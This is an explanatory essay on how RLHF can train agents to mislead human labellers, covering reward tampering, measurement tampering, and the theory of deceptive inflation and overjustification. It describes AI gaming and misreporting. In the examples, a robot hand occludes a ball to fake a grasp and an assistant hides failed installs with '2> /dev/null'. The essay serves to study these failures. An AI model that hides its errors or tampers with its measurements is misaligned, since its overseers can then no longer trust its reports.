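# Training an agent on human labels when its actions can mislead the labeller

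## The agent, the labeller and the world between them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is a method of training a machine-learning system on people's judgements of its behaviour. Engineers use it when they can recognise a good result, such as a helpful answer or a robot's backflip, but cannot write a formula for one. The method's weakness is that people can judge only what they observe, and an agent that acts in the world can affect what they observe. The agent can then get a good judgement either by producing the result the person wanted or by producing something the person mistakes for it.

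A *label* is a human judgement attached to an example or an action, such as a rating, a yes or no, or a choice between two options. The *labelling process* is everything between the state of the world and the recorded label, including the sensors, what the person sees, what the person believes, and the record itself. An agent *misleads the labeller* when it acts so that the label is better than the true outcome deserves.

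### From labels to behaviour

Supervised learning is the simplest use of labels. For example, someone collects a thousand photographs, a person marks each one "food" or "not food", and an algorithm adjusts a model until its outputs match the marks. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard formal version. The training set consists of pairs (x, y), an example and its label, and each pair is an independent draw from one probability distribution. The aim is to find a model f with the smallest possible average loss, where the loss is a number that grows as f(x) gets further from y. Nobody knows the distribution, but if tomorrow's photographs come from the same one, the model's error on photographs held back from training is a fair estimate of its error tomorrow.

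An agent acts as well as classifies, and the rule it uses to choose actions is its *policy*. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses a thermostat as the example. The state is the room temperature, the action is turning the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. At first the thermostat switches the heater on and off at random. Over many rounds of trial and error, it settles on a policy like "on below 70, off otherwise", because that earns more reward. This loop of acting, collecting reward and adjusting the policy is reinforcement learning.

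The thermostat's reward is a one-line formula. A backflip is harder: OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes two hours spent writing a reward function by hand, for a flip that looked less elegant than one learned from human judgements. The alternative is a *reward model*, a model that predicts the rating a human would give. Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and asked which was better. Their reward model gives each clip a score r, and it treats the probability that a person prefers clip A to clip B as

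e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

Equal scores mean the labeller is equally likely to choose either option, and a lead of two points means about an 88% chance of choosing the higher-scoring one. Fitting the scores to the recorded choices is ordinary supervised learning. The policy then trains to maximise the scores. The backflip took around 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time, while the policy gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience. For nearly everything the robot did, the reward model's prediction therefore took the place of a human judgement.

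RLHF is the whole cycle in which the policy acts, people compare samples of what it did, the reward model is refitted, and the policy trains on the new scores. (Some versions skip the reward model and use the ratings directly.) For a chatbot, the samples are two answers to the same question, such as how to sleep better, and the rater picks one. Lambert points out that this setting usually has no state transitions, since the prompts come from a fixed dataset and the answer to one does not determine the next. The chatbot's action still shapes the belief behind the label, because the rater judges the answer's quality by reading it. RLHF is now one stage of training among several, alongside imitation of good answers and reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, and it is still the stage used for qualities that are hard to quantify.

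### Food in the room

Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, give an example simple enough to use throughout this subject. Engineers want a system to put food in a room. To teach it, they place various objects on a scale in front of a camera and give the system the readings, with human labels that mark food as good and everything else as bad. Alternatively, they put a person in the room to press a button when there is food, and the system receives reward for each press.

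Suppose the system can make an object that weighs as much as a sandwich and looks a lot like one from where the camera and the person are. The camera image and scale reading are what a sandwich would produce, and the person presses the button, but the object isn't a sandwich. Taylor and colleagues also describe a cruder version, in which the system puts a printed photograph of a sandwich in front of the lens and a rock of the same weight on the scale, and somehow tricks the person into pressing the button. In both versions, the training data fit the fake as well as they fit a real sandwich.

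Arbital's *Environmental goals* gives a similar example with an apricot on a plate, and says that the arrangement works as long as the button press coincides with a real apricot. The designers intended there to be one effective way to get the button pressed, and a weak agent that can only carry fruit across the room has only that one. An agent that can do more may have other ways to get the button pressed, perhaps easier ones.

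### Three ways for a label to be wrong

Wrong labels are an old problem in machine learning, and most work on them concerns milder errors than the fake sandwich.

Random noise is the mildest kind of labelling error. The person's finger sometimes slips, regardless of what is on the scale. The usual model is a table of the probabilities that a true label i is recorded as label j, whatever the particular example. Christiano and colleagues used a similar idea in their reward model, which assumes a 10% chance that the rater answers at random. Noise is harmful because a large network can memorise wrong labels along with right ones. Song and colleagues cite estimates that between 8.0% and 38.5% of the labels in real datasets are corrupt. But noise doesn't change which objects earn more presses. If the person presses wrongly one time in ten, real food still earns a press nine times in ten and a stone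 one time in ten, so an agent seeking presses should still bring food.

Honest error on fixed data is worse than random error because the mistake depends on the example. A labeller looking at photographs will mistake wax fruit for real fruit nearly every time. Other labellers will make the same mistake, so averaging their answers does not help, and a model trained on the labels will reproduce the error. The harm is limited because the model's outputs cannot add more wax fruit to the photographs. If 5 in 1,000 photographs show wax fruit, then about 5 in 1,000 of the test photographs do too, and a model that predicts the labels perfectly is still right about the food about 99.5% of the time.

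An agent can make the labeller err more often by putting more wax fruit in the room. If wax fruit is easier to get than real fruit, and the person presses the button for both, a policy trained on the presses can end up delivering wax every time. The labeller's error rate then rises from 0.5% to 100%. The reward model still predicts the presses perfectly, but its accuracy in predicting whether there is food falls from 99.5% to zero. The test on held-back photographs did not reveal this problem because they were taken before the agent had acted.

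The difference shows up in the mathematics of *performative prediction*, the study of models that influence the data they are about. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, write θ for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from putting that model to use. Ordinary theory measures a model's average loss, its risk, on one fixed distribution. Here θ appears twice, as the thing under test and as a cause of the test. If φ is the model now in use, the risk of replacing it with θ splits into two parts:

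Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

The part before the plus sign shrinks when the new model fits present data better, which they call *learning*. The bracket becomes negative when the new model changes the data distribution to one where low loss is easier to get, which they call *steering*. For a folder of photographs, D(θ) is the same for every θ, so the bracket is exactly zero, however many labels are wrong and however systematic the errors are. The assumption that training and test examples share a source therefore still holds when labels contain random noise or honest errors, but fails when the agent itself influences the labels.

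Breaking that assumption is not bad in itself. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives the example of a system that warns drivers of imminent collisions. If it works, there are fewer collisions, so the system has changed its own data in a way people welcome. The thermostat also changes its data whenever it warms the room. Such a change becomes a problem when it makes the label a less reliable guide to the fact. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes its field as a search for algorithms that do well on the distributions their own models induce. The wax-fruit agent does very well by that measure if the only data are button presses.

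Collecting fresh labels throughout training fixes one version of the problem. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the beginning of training, the policy moved on to behaviour that the reward model had not been trained on. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points without ever scoring any, which led to extremely long volleys. People who label throughout training see the new behaviour and can mark it down, but only if they can tell that it is bad. If the behaviour misleads them, their fresh labels will favour it.

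### Where an action can enter

An agent can interfere at several points between the food and the recorded label, and a remedy that protects one point may not protect the others.

Of the places where the agent can mislead the labeller, the scene itself is nearest to the goal. Examples are the sandwich-like object and the cheap fake apricots on Arbital's list. The labeller sees a fake, even though every instrument works and nothing blocks the view.

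The agent can also leave the scene alone and change what the person is shown, as with the printed photograph in front of the lens. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a small grid world in which an agent collects reward for the diamonds visible in a goal area. The agent can observe only four tiles at a time, and by visiting a special tile it can add a fake diamond to its view. It gets the highest observed reward by covering all four tiles with fakes and then going to the goal area. The paper also gives the hypothetical example of a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination, and stops driving. Where there are several instruments, the agent has to tamper with enough of them at once. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) uses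 the term *measurement tampering* for manipulating multiple measurements to create the illusion of good results.

The agent can also interfere at a third place, the person's beliefs or preferences. According to Krueger and colleagues, a news recommender scored on predicting clicks can do better by making its users more predictable, as well as by predicting well. It might shift their interests or drive away readers who are hard to predict. Krueger and colleagues also note that the same can happen wherever training uses human feedback, since preferences that are easier to satisfy lead to better feedback. In the food example, the system might persuade the person that a bowl of flavoured foam counts as lunch. The person would then press the button knowing exactly what is in the bowl. This case is awkward because people also change their minds for good reasons, and a labelling process that treated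 every change of mind as interference would be useless.

The last thing the agent can affect is the record of the label. Arbital lists control of the physical button, of the link between the button and the reward signal, and of the signal itself. Everitt and colleagues mention a real bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves. A capable agent could in principle use the bug to set its own score. When the agent tampers with the record, the person may still correctly believe that there is no food in the room, so "misleading the labeller" describes these cases only loosely. They still fit the definition, because the recorded label is better than the outcome deserves.

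These places differ in whether the agent changes how facts turn into labels. A fake sandwich leaves the person's way of judging unchanged, and the agent has merely found an example that the person gets wrong. Persuading the person or rewiring the button changes how the labels are produced. Everitt and colleagues use *tampering* only for influence on the reward process, and distinguish it from gaming a reward function that was faulty from the start. The food is missing in either case, but the distinction matters for remedies because a description of a labeller's fixed blind spots will not cover a labeller whom the agent has changed.

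### The robot hand of 2017

The best-known early case of raters misreading what they saw dates from June 2017, when OpenAI announced its work with DeepMind on learning from comparisons. A simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball, but it learned to place itself between the camera and the ball so that it only appeared to be grasping it, and the raters approved. The engineers fixed the problem for that task by adding thick white lines to the picture to help people estimate depth.

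The case is weak evidence because it is one anecdote about one task, with no count of how often the behaviour appeared. The raters also had good excuses for being misled. In the experiments that Christiano and colleagues published from the same project, clips lasted one or two seconds and raters typically took three to five seconds to answer. Still, the case shows how little an agent needs to mislead a rater. There is no reason to think the agent represented a rater, a camera, or the difference between holding a ball and seeming to hold it. Some positions of the hand led to better ratings, and training made those positions more common.

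The thermostat could do the same. If it could switch a lamp beside its sensor and were rewarded according to the sensor's reading, a policy that lit the lamp whenever the reading dropped below 70°F could collect full reward in a freezing room. That policy would contain no concept of a room, let alone of an engineer to deceive. Everitt and colleagues quote the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who wrote that "competence often precedes comprehension". An agent will not necessarily use an opportunity for such behaviour. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *present* if the behaviour would raise the agent's performance and *pursued* if the agent actually behaves that way. Limited capacity, too little training data or chance can keep a present incentive from being pursued.

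## How training comes to favour misleading the labeller

Training can produce an agent like the robot hand whenever the agent's behaviour varies, the labeller sees only part of the result, and training reinforces whatever behaviour earned good labels.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with an assistant that installs software while a person judges its work from a log of messages. As its commands vary slightly between attempts, the assistant at some point happens to add `2> /dev/null`, a standard suffix that discards error messages. The installation fails, as it would have without the suffix, but the log shows no error, so the person rates the attempt above one with a visible failure. Training then makes the suffix slightly more likely, and the next batch of attempts contains more logs without errors for the person to reward. If each round of training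 doubled the odds of using the suffix, its frequency would rise from one attempt in a hundred to about nine in ten after ten rounds.

In *33 - RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* (Filan, 2024), Emmons, a co-author of that work, says the team wanted an account of deception that is "agnostic to the agent's internal mental processes". He gives the example of a robot that opens a refrigerator door in front of its owner, who for some reason concludes that the robot has cleaned the whole house. If this happens once, it is an accident, but if opening the door reliably brings a thumbs-up, training will make the robot do it more often.

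### Trial and planning

An agent that learns by trial and error can only learn to repeat what it has already done, which protects the labeller from some tricks. Putting the photograph in front of the lens works only if there is also a rock on the scale, because an empty scale reveals the trick. If the agent tries each step independently once in a hundred attempts, it tries both together once in ten thousand. Neither step earns any reward alone, so training does not lead the agent towards combining them. Tricks that earn reward after one small change, such as adding a suffix or moving a robot hand slightly, are much easier to find.

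Planning removes that protection. An agent that can predict the results of its actions and the labels that will follow can compare actions it has never taken and choose the one with the best predicted label. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) describes a harmless agent of this kind, which ranks its leading candidate actions by predicted reward. If an agent could predict well enough what the person will approve, the same search could arrive at the photograph and the rock together on the first attempt. Everitt and colleagues see no principled reason why an advanced system designed to maximise reward could not find such exploits, since people can easily see how they raise reward.

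RLHF mixes the two, because the policy learns by trial but a reward model scores nearly all the trials. The line between the two kinds of agent is also not sharp. *General agents contain world models* (2025) shows that one can recover a predictive model of the environment from a sufficiently capable agent's policy. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) found that a language model's honesty depended much more on its beliefs about what the grader rewards late in reinforcement learning than it did early on.

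Using a predictor adds a second source of error. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes how stronger optimisation can keep raising the reward model's score while people's actual preference for the results levels off or falls. In this case the reward model is wrong about what the person prefers, as with the endless volleys in Pong. The error resembles misleading the labeller, but fresh human judgements can expose it. The textbook recommends checking the final system against judgements that were not used in training.

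### Why a fixed set of labels creates no pressure by itself

A reward model trained on recorded comparisons cannot add fakes to them, just as a classifier cannot add pictures of wax fruit to the photographs it is trained on. The reward model may well learn to score fake food as highly as real food, but this does no harm until something selects for high scores.

Best-of-n sampling can favour misleading answers without reinforcement learning. The chatbot isn't retrained. It writes n answers, and the user gets the one the reward model scores highest. Suppose 1% of the chatbot's answers are misleading, and each of these scores above every honest answer. A user who gets a single answer sees a misleading one 1% of the time, while a user who gets the best of a hundred sees one about 63% of the time.

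An experiment by Krueger and colleagues shows how easily training can come to include a selection step. Their learner predicts two random quantities that both average zero, so the right prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes less variable and easier to predict later. Ordinary training, which corrects each prediction by its immediate error, did not lead the learner to exploit this. The experimenters then added population-based training, which runs several learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with altered copies of the best fifth. Learners could then exploit the effect at high rates, even though the measure of performance had not changed. The new step compared learners after their earlier predictions had affected the task, so it favoured those whose predictions had made the task easier. Filan makes the related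 point that a person who picks whatever looks best can get the same result, even if no system aims to look good.

### What training maximises

Lang and colleagues model this mathematically. An agent passes through a sequence of states s, and the person cares about the total reward along the way, called the *return*, G(s). Training should raise J(π), the average return of a policy π. The agent sees the states in full, but the person sees only observations o, such as the log. From these the person forms a belief B(s | o), the probability they give to each sequence that could have produced o. Because of this *partial observability*, different sequences can look the same to the person.

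The person then judges a sequence by its expected return under that belief. If O(s) stands for what the person sees when s happens, the return as it looks to the labeller is

G_obs(s) = the sum over all s′ of B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′).

For example, if a log is equally likely to have come from a run worth 10 or a run worth −2, the person values it at 4, whichever run produced it. J_obs(π) is the average of G_obs over the sequences that π produces.

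Standard RLHF maximises J_obs, for a simple reason. In the reward model's formula, only differences in score affect the choices, so enough choices reveal all the differences. The standard algorithm treats the labeller as someone who saw everything, so it credits the differences to the sequences themselves and ends up with G_obs in place of G. (It may be off by a constant, which does not affect which policy comes out best.)

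This argument assumes unlimited comparisons and a labeller whose mistakes follow the formula exactly. Both assumptions favour RLHF, as Emmons and Filan agree, so failures that appear under them are unlikely to go away with real labellers. The theory also assumes that the labeller's values and way of forming beliefs stay fixed, so it covers the fake sandwich and the photograph in front of the lens, but not an agent that persuades the labeller to count flavoured foam as lunch, or one that rewires the button.

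### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

An agent can raise J_obs without raising J by making the labeller overestimate it more or underestimate it less. Lang and colleagues define the *overestimation error* E⁺ of a sequence as G_obs − G when that is positive, and zero otherwise. The *underestimation error* E⁻ is G − G_obs when that is positive, and zero otherwise. A policy's two errors are the averages of E⁺ and E⁻ over the sequences it produces.

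A policy shows *deceptive inflation* relative to a reference policy if its average overestimation error is larger and its J_obs is higher. In the conversation with Filan, Emmons gives the example of a child who sweeps the dirt under the furniture when their parents ask for a clean house.

A policy shows *overjustification* if its average underestimation error is smaller but its true return J is lower. The same child, carrying a broom from room to room, takes a detour through the living room so that the parents can see the cleaning in progress. They now have a more accurate idea of how much work the child is doing, but the work takes longer and the child keeps walking past the television. Only deceptive inflation misleads the labeller into giving a better label than the outcome deserves.

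Both definitions use the truly best policy as their reference. They need a reference because every labeller is ignorant of something. Emmons gives the example of a robot that stands still instead of reading the phone book aloud. Its owner does not learn the name on page 79, but few people would call that deceptive. The definitions count only errors about the return, which excludes facts the person does not care about, and they compare the agent with the best policy, which excludes errors that even that policy would cause. Filan notes the awkward consequence that an agent can count as deceptive merely for telling the person less than the best policy does, if that policy happens to tell them many things as a by-product. Emmons accepts that another reference policy might sometimes be more sensible, but thinks the main theorem would fail for an arbitrary one.

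### How much better a worse policy has to look

That result, Theorem 4.5, assumes that observations are deterministic, so a given state always produces the same observation, though different states may produce the same one. If a policy π* is truly best but does not maximise J_obs, and a policy π_obs maximises J_obs but is not truly best, then π_obs must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to π*.

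The proof is short. A single sequence cannot be both overestimated and underestimated, so E⁺ − E⁻ always equals G_obs − G. Averaged over a policy's behaviour, this says that

average E⁺ − average E⁻ = J_obs − J.

When the policy changes from π* to π_obs, J_obs rises and J falls, so the right-hand side rises. The left-hand side must rise too, which requires more overestimation or less underestimation. More overestimation together with the higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and less underestimation together with the lower J is overjustification. The algebra does not use the assumption of deterministic observations, which serves to guarantee that RLHF learns G_obs.

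Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, put the same fact in terms of a price. Call Δ(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π) the evaluation error of a policy. Since π_obs looks at least as good as π*, J(π_obs) + Δ(π_obs) ≥ J(π*) + Δ(π*), and rearranging gives

Δ(π_obs) − Δ(π*) ≥ J(π*) − J(π_obs).

A worse policy can win only if its evaluation error exceeds the better policy's by at least the true return it loses. Suppose a fresh sandwich is worth 10 and the person, who cannot quite rule out a fake, rates it 9, an evaluation error of −1. A stale sandwich worth 8 loses 2 points of true return, so it wins if the person overrates it by more than 1. A fake worth nothing loses 10 points, so the person has to overrate it by more than 9. Other things being equal, small deteriorations that the labeller fails to notice are therefore easier to reward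 than outright fakes. Only differences in error matter, so a labeller who rates everything 5 points too high gives the fake no advantage.

The winning policy can also look worse than it is and still be the wrong choice, as in a case constructed by Lang and colleagues. This version adds food and numbers. Good soup is worth 10 and spoiled soup −50, and both come in identical closed flasks. A fresh roll is worth 6 and a stale one 4, and they look alike. A person who thinks the alternatives equally likely values any flask at −20 and any roll at 5, so the agent brings a roll. If the roll is fresh, the person underrates it by 1 point, but good soup would have been worth 4 points more. Labels cannot lead the agent to the good soup because the person cannot tell it from spoiled soup.

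### The hidden error message

The software assistant's task is to install Nvidia's graphics drivers and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general computations on graphics cards. In Lang and colleagues' version, installing the drivers earns 1 point and installing CUDA earns another 10. A failed CUDA installation loses 5 points if the error appears in the log and 5 + r if the assistant hides it, where r is how much the person dislikes the concealment itself. After installing the drivers, the assistant can stop, install CUDA with full logging, or install CUDA with the suffix that discards errors. The suffix does not affect success messages, so a successful installation looks the same either way.

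Everything turns on how the person reads a log that reports the drivers and contains nothing about CUDA. The assistant may have stopped there, for a total of 1. Or it may have tried CUDA, failed and hidden the error, for a total of 1 − (5 + r). If the person's suspicion of a hidden failure is p_H, the silent log looks worth 1 − p_H(5 + r). A log with a visible failure is worth 1 − 5 = −4. Hiding therefore pays when

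1 − p_H(5 + r) > −4, which is the same as p_H < 5/(5 + r).

With r = 1, the threshold is 5/6, or about 83%. If CUDA installs successfully half the time, the average returns are as follows.

| After installing the drivers | True return J | J_obs at 50% suspicion | J_obs at 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| Install CUDA, log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA, hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

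Logging errors gives the highest true return. But if the labeller thinks a silent log has a 50% chance of hiding a failure, hiding errors looks best, because a silent log seems worth −2 and a visible failure −4. Hiding errors lowers the true return by 0.5 but raises the evaluation error by 1.5, so the return the labeller perceives goes up, which is deceptive inflation. At 90% suspicion, a silent log seems worth −4.4, which is worse than a visible failure. The evaluation error from hiding is then only 0.3, less than the 0.5 loss in true return, so RLHF favours the honest policy.

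The threshold is surprisingly high. A person who thinks it 70% likely that a silent log conceals a failure still rewards the assistant for concealing failures, because a 30% chance that nothing went wrong is better than the certainty that something did. The threshold falls if the person minds concealment more, and is 50% at r = 5. The threshold does not depend on how often the installation succeeds, since the two ways of installing CUDA differ only when the installation fails.

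Lang and colleagues checked this by fitting a reward model to a simulated labeller's choices and then computing the best policy for that model. All ten training runs at 50% suspicion produced the error-hiding policy. When they varied the suspicion and the penalty r, the behaviour switched exactly where the formula predicts. The experiment confirms the theory for standard reward learning, but it does not measure how suspicious real people are, because the labeller was simulated.

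### When more suspicion does not help

Making labellers more suspicious does not always solve the problem. Suppose that, in the example, CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time. The assistant should then stop after the drivers, for a return of 1, because installing CUDA has an average return of −2.5 with full logging and −3.4 with errors hidden.

RLHF never leads the assistant to stop, however suspicious the person is. Stopping always leaves a silent log, while hiding errors leaves the same silent log 90% of the time and a visible success the other 10%, so hiding always looks better. At 90% suspicion, attempting the installation with full logging looks best, at −2.5, compared with about −2.9 for hiding errors and −4.4 for stopping. This is overjustification, in which the assistant takes a risk that isn't worthwhile and shows the likely failure openly because the person would otherwise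 suspect a secret one. Compared with stopping, the true return falls by 3.5, and the evaluation error rises by 5.4 because the person had underrated stopping by that much.

In a second example from Lang and colleagues, the assistant installs the programming language Python and then NumPy, a library for numerical work. NumPy's installer reports only errors by default, so a successful installation adds nothing to the log. The assistant can also turn on verbose logging, which proves that the installation worked but adds text the person does not want. With a 50% chance of success and a 1-point penalty for the extra text, the best policy is to install NumPy quietly, but RLHF never selects it. If the person believes there is more than a 30% chance that a log without any mention of NumPy means a quiet success, the assistant does better by skipping NumPy, because the person may think it was installed.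 If the person believes the chance is below 30%, the assistant does better with verbose logging.

Emmons explains the pattern to Filan as follows. With deterministic observations, RLHF in effect ranks every possible course of events by how good the labeller estimates it to be, and picks the top one. Good work that the labeller never sees cannot come first, so the top place goes either to good work with proof attached or to something that only looks like good work. Filan compares the extra effort of providing proof to a tax on people for being on guard against deception, and Emmons broadly agrees. Emmons also sees a hopeful side, because the same pressure that rewards hiding failures also rewards informing the person about successes.

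### Training without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the policy directly to make the outputs people preferred more likely. This does not remove the problem, because the error is already in people's choices. Lang and colleagues rely on an earlier result by Joey Hejna and Dorsa Sadigh that a wider family of methods, including DPO, converges on a policy that maximises an implicit reward, the one that best matches those choices. If people based those choices on partial observations, the implicit reward yields G_obs, and Theorem 4.5 applies as before.

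In the CUDA example, a person with 50% suspicion values a silent log two points above a visible failure, so they pick it about 88% of the time. A reward model would turn those choices into a higher score for hiding errors, while DPO directly makes the agent more likely to hide them. DPO often works from a fixed set of comparisons, so the agent may try nothing new and may miss tricks unlike any in the set. But the fixed set is no longer harmless, because DPO optimises the policy against it from the first step.

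### A labeller who knew the policy

Lang and colleagues prove that J_obs equals J if the person knows exactly which policy the agent follows, knows how the world works, and reasons perfectly from the observations. Such a person can still misjudge a single run. But if 40% of the silent logs from this agent conceal a failure, the person's suspicion is exactly 40%, so the overestimates and underestimates cancel. The person could also work out the policy's average return without seeing a log, from the policy alone. For example, an assistant that always installs CUDA with errors hidden produces a silent log only when it has failed. A person who knows this has a suspicion of 100% and values the policy at 3, its true return in the table.

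The person's belief has to change with every policy under comparison, which is difficult because training keeps changing the policy. Suppose the assistant currently always stops after installing the drivers, and the person knows it. No silent log hides an error, so the correct level of suspicion is zero. At zero suspicion, a policy of hiding errors looks worth 6, its highest possible value, while the honest installation looks worth 3.5. A person who accurately knows how the agent behaved before therefore gives the largest reward to an agent that has just started hiding errors.

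Suppose the person then becomes fully suspicious. Logging errors now scores better, so the assistant goes back to it. But once the assistant logs everything, there are no more silent logs to keep the person suspicious. If suspicion drops below 83%, hiding errors scores better again. In Filan's general version of the puzzle, a person who thinks the robot is 80% likely to be deceptive gets one that wastes effort proving its honesty, while a person who puts the chance at 1% gets one that deceives.

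Emmons answers that people could choose how suspicious to be by considering the agent their suspicion will produce, instead of aiming only to be right about the current agent. The team has not worked out how to reach a good balance between the two. They do study a corrected learner that accounts for a known belief, but standard RLHF makes no such correction. When CUDA succeeds only 10% of the time, no level of suspicion on the person's part would make the assistant stop after installing the drivers.

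## Why the labels alone do not reveal it

An engineer who suspects that the software assistant is hiding its failures would find nothing wrong in the labels, because the logs misled the labeller. Collecting more labels of the same kind would not show whether the suspicion is right either, and this limit applies to any set of human labels.

Labels can always be read in two ways. The *world hypothesis* is that they record the fact of interest, such as whether there is food in the room. The *labelling hypothesis* is that they record only the output of the labelling process, such as whether the person in the room presses the button. The two hypotheses predict the same label when the person is right. When the person is wrong, only the labelling hypothesis predicts the recorded label. Because every label comes from the labelling process, the labelling hypothesis fits any set of labels at least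 as well as the world hypothesis does.

### The bridge and the film of a bridge

In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, Demski uses the example of a system that learns to build bridges from examples. In the simplest design, a network learns to tell camera footage of successful bridge-building from everything else, and an agent acts to produce footage that the network classifies as successful. Such an agent can play a film of bridge-building in front of its own camera. The engineers can put a television in front of the camera themselves and label the footage "not a bridge", which teaches the network to reject televisions. But they would have to think of every other trick in advance, and the agent may keep learning new ones after the network has stopped changing.

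Demski then considers a better design, in which the system first learns a model of the world simply by predicting well. Separately, it learns a rule that sorts states of that model, rather than camera images, into bridge-building and everything else. This design should handle new tricks better. When a film is playing in front of the camera, the model contains a television and no bridge, so the rule can reject the film even if nobody has shown the system that trick.

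However, the modelled world also contains the people doing the labelling. "What humans label as building bridges" describes a physical fact just as "building bridges" does, and the first description is always at least as accurate on the training examples. Demski uses it literally, to mean the particular situations that someone recorded as training examples for this system and labelled as bridge-building.

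No negative example can rule out the labelling hypothesis. The engineers would need a situation that people labelled "bridge", so that the hypothesis counts it as a bridge, but that also carries the label "not a bridge". One example cannot carry both labels. With the television, the image looked like a bridge and the label could contradict it. But the labelling hypothesis is about the label itself, so correcting a label also changes what the hypothesis predicts.

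Suppose an inspector goes back over the food data, bites into every piece of fruit and corrects the labels on the wax ones. The new labels are better, and they rule out the reading "looks like food from the doorway". But the labelling process now includes a bite, so the corrected labels fit "whatever passes the look and the bite" as well as they fit "food". These two readings will differ once an agent finds something inedible that passes both tests, such as flavoured foam.

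### What the mistakes cost

How much better the labelling hypothesis fits depends on how often the labeller errs, and the difference can be measured in bits. If a hypothesis gave probability p to what actually happened, the surprisal of that outcome is log₂(1/p) bits. This is close to 0 for an outcome predicted with near certainty, 1 bit for a coin flip, and several bits for an unlikely outcome. The hypothesis with the lower total surprisal explains the data better, and each bit of difference doubles the odds in its favour.

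Take 1,000 labels of which 20, or 2%, are mistakes, because the person took wax fruit for real fruit. The world hypothesis does not indicate which labels will be wrong, so it does best by giving a 98% probability to the correct label every time. Each of the 980 correct labels then costs about 0.029 bits and each of the 20 mistakes about 5.64 bits:

980 × 0.029 + 20 × 5.64 ≈ 141 bits.

A labelling hypothesis that includes the rule "wax fruit gets a press" predicts all 1,000 labels with near certainty. If it and the hypothesis the engineers want were equally plausible beforehand, the labels now favour the labelling hypothesis by more than 10⁴² to 1. The evidence in its favour grows by about 0.14 bits with each new label, reaching about 1,414 bits after 10,000 labels. More data therefore counts further against the hypothesis the engineers want, although it usually helps a learner reject a wrong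 one.

Only predictable mistakes create this gap. If the 20 mistakes are slips of the finger, neither hypothesis can predict them and both need 141 bits. In an intermediate case, the labelling hypothesis narrows the mistakes down to 40 objects that the person gets wrong half the time. Those 40 take 1 bit each, so the gap shrinks to about 101 bits. *AGI Ruin*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that raters' errors are regular enough to describe compactly, so the best explanation of their answers predicts the errors too. The essay includes no measurements, and the predictable share surely varies from one data set to another.

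A preference for simple hypotheses can outweigh the difference in fit for a while. "What this person would press for" may take longer to specify than "food", because it has to cover the person's blind spots. If the extra description takes 1,000 bits, an ideal learner that counts both length and errors keeps the "food" hypothesis until the labeller's mistakes add more than 1,000 bits of error.

| Predictable mistakes | Gap per 1,000 labels | Labels needed to outweigh 1,000 bits |
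|---|---|---|
| 5% | 286 bits | about 3,500 |
| 2% | 141 bits | about 7,100 |
| 0.1% | 11 bits | about 88,000 |
| None | 0 bits | no number is enough |

Careful labelling therefore helps a great deal. But the figure of 1,000 bits is only an illustration, and the true one could be much smaller. A system that predicts people well already has a model of what this person would press for, so pointing to that model might take hardly more bits than pointing to food. (Research on eliciting latent knowledge calls a system that answers in this way a human simulator.)

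The calculation also describes an ideal learner, and a neural network does not list hypotheses and add up bits. Training might settle on the concept of food early and keep it. The argument shows only that the labels do not favour that outcome. Even with a perfect labeller, the network could learn either reading, since the two would differ only on objects like the fake sandwich, which are not in the data.

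### Two worlds with the same rewards

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, give the problem a general form. They start from the usual model of states, actions and rewards, the Markov decision process, with a reward between 0 and 1 for each state. To this they add a *corruption function* C, which turns the true reward R in a state s into the reward the agent observes:

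observed reward = C_s(R(s)).

The corruption function C_s leaves the reward unchanged in a state without corruption. In the paper's example of corruption, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so it observes the maximum reward of 1. The corruption function for the shower turns every true reward into 1. A corruption function can also describe a software bug, a deceived supervisor or a hijacked reward signal. For an agent trained on human labels, the true reward is the one the outcome deserves, and the observed reward is the label.

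A policy's *regret* in a given world is how much less true reward it collects than the best policy for that world would. Since the agent does not know which world it is in, its policy is judged by its worst-case regret over all the worlds the agent cannot rule out. The "no free lunch" theorem applies to an agent that cannot rule out any true reward function or any corruption function. Whatever policy this agent follows, its worst-case regret is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have.

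The proof gives every world a mirror image. Take a world with true reward R and corruption function C, and let the agent act for t steps. In the mirror world, the true reward is 1 − R(s) and the corruption function turns x into C_s(1 − x). The agent there observes

C_s(1 − (1 − R(s))) = C_s(R(s)),

which is exactly what it observes in the original world. A policy can respond only to observations, so it behaves the same way in both. If it collects a total true reward of G in the original, it collects t − G in the mirror world.

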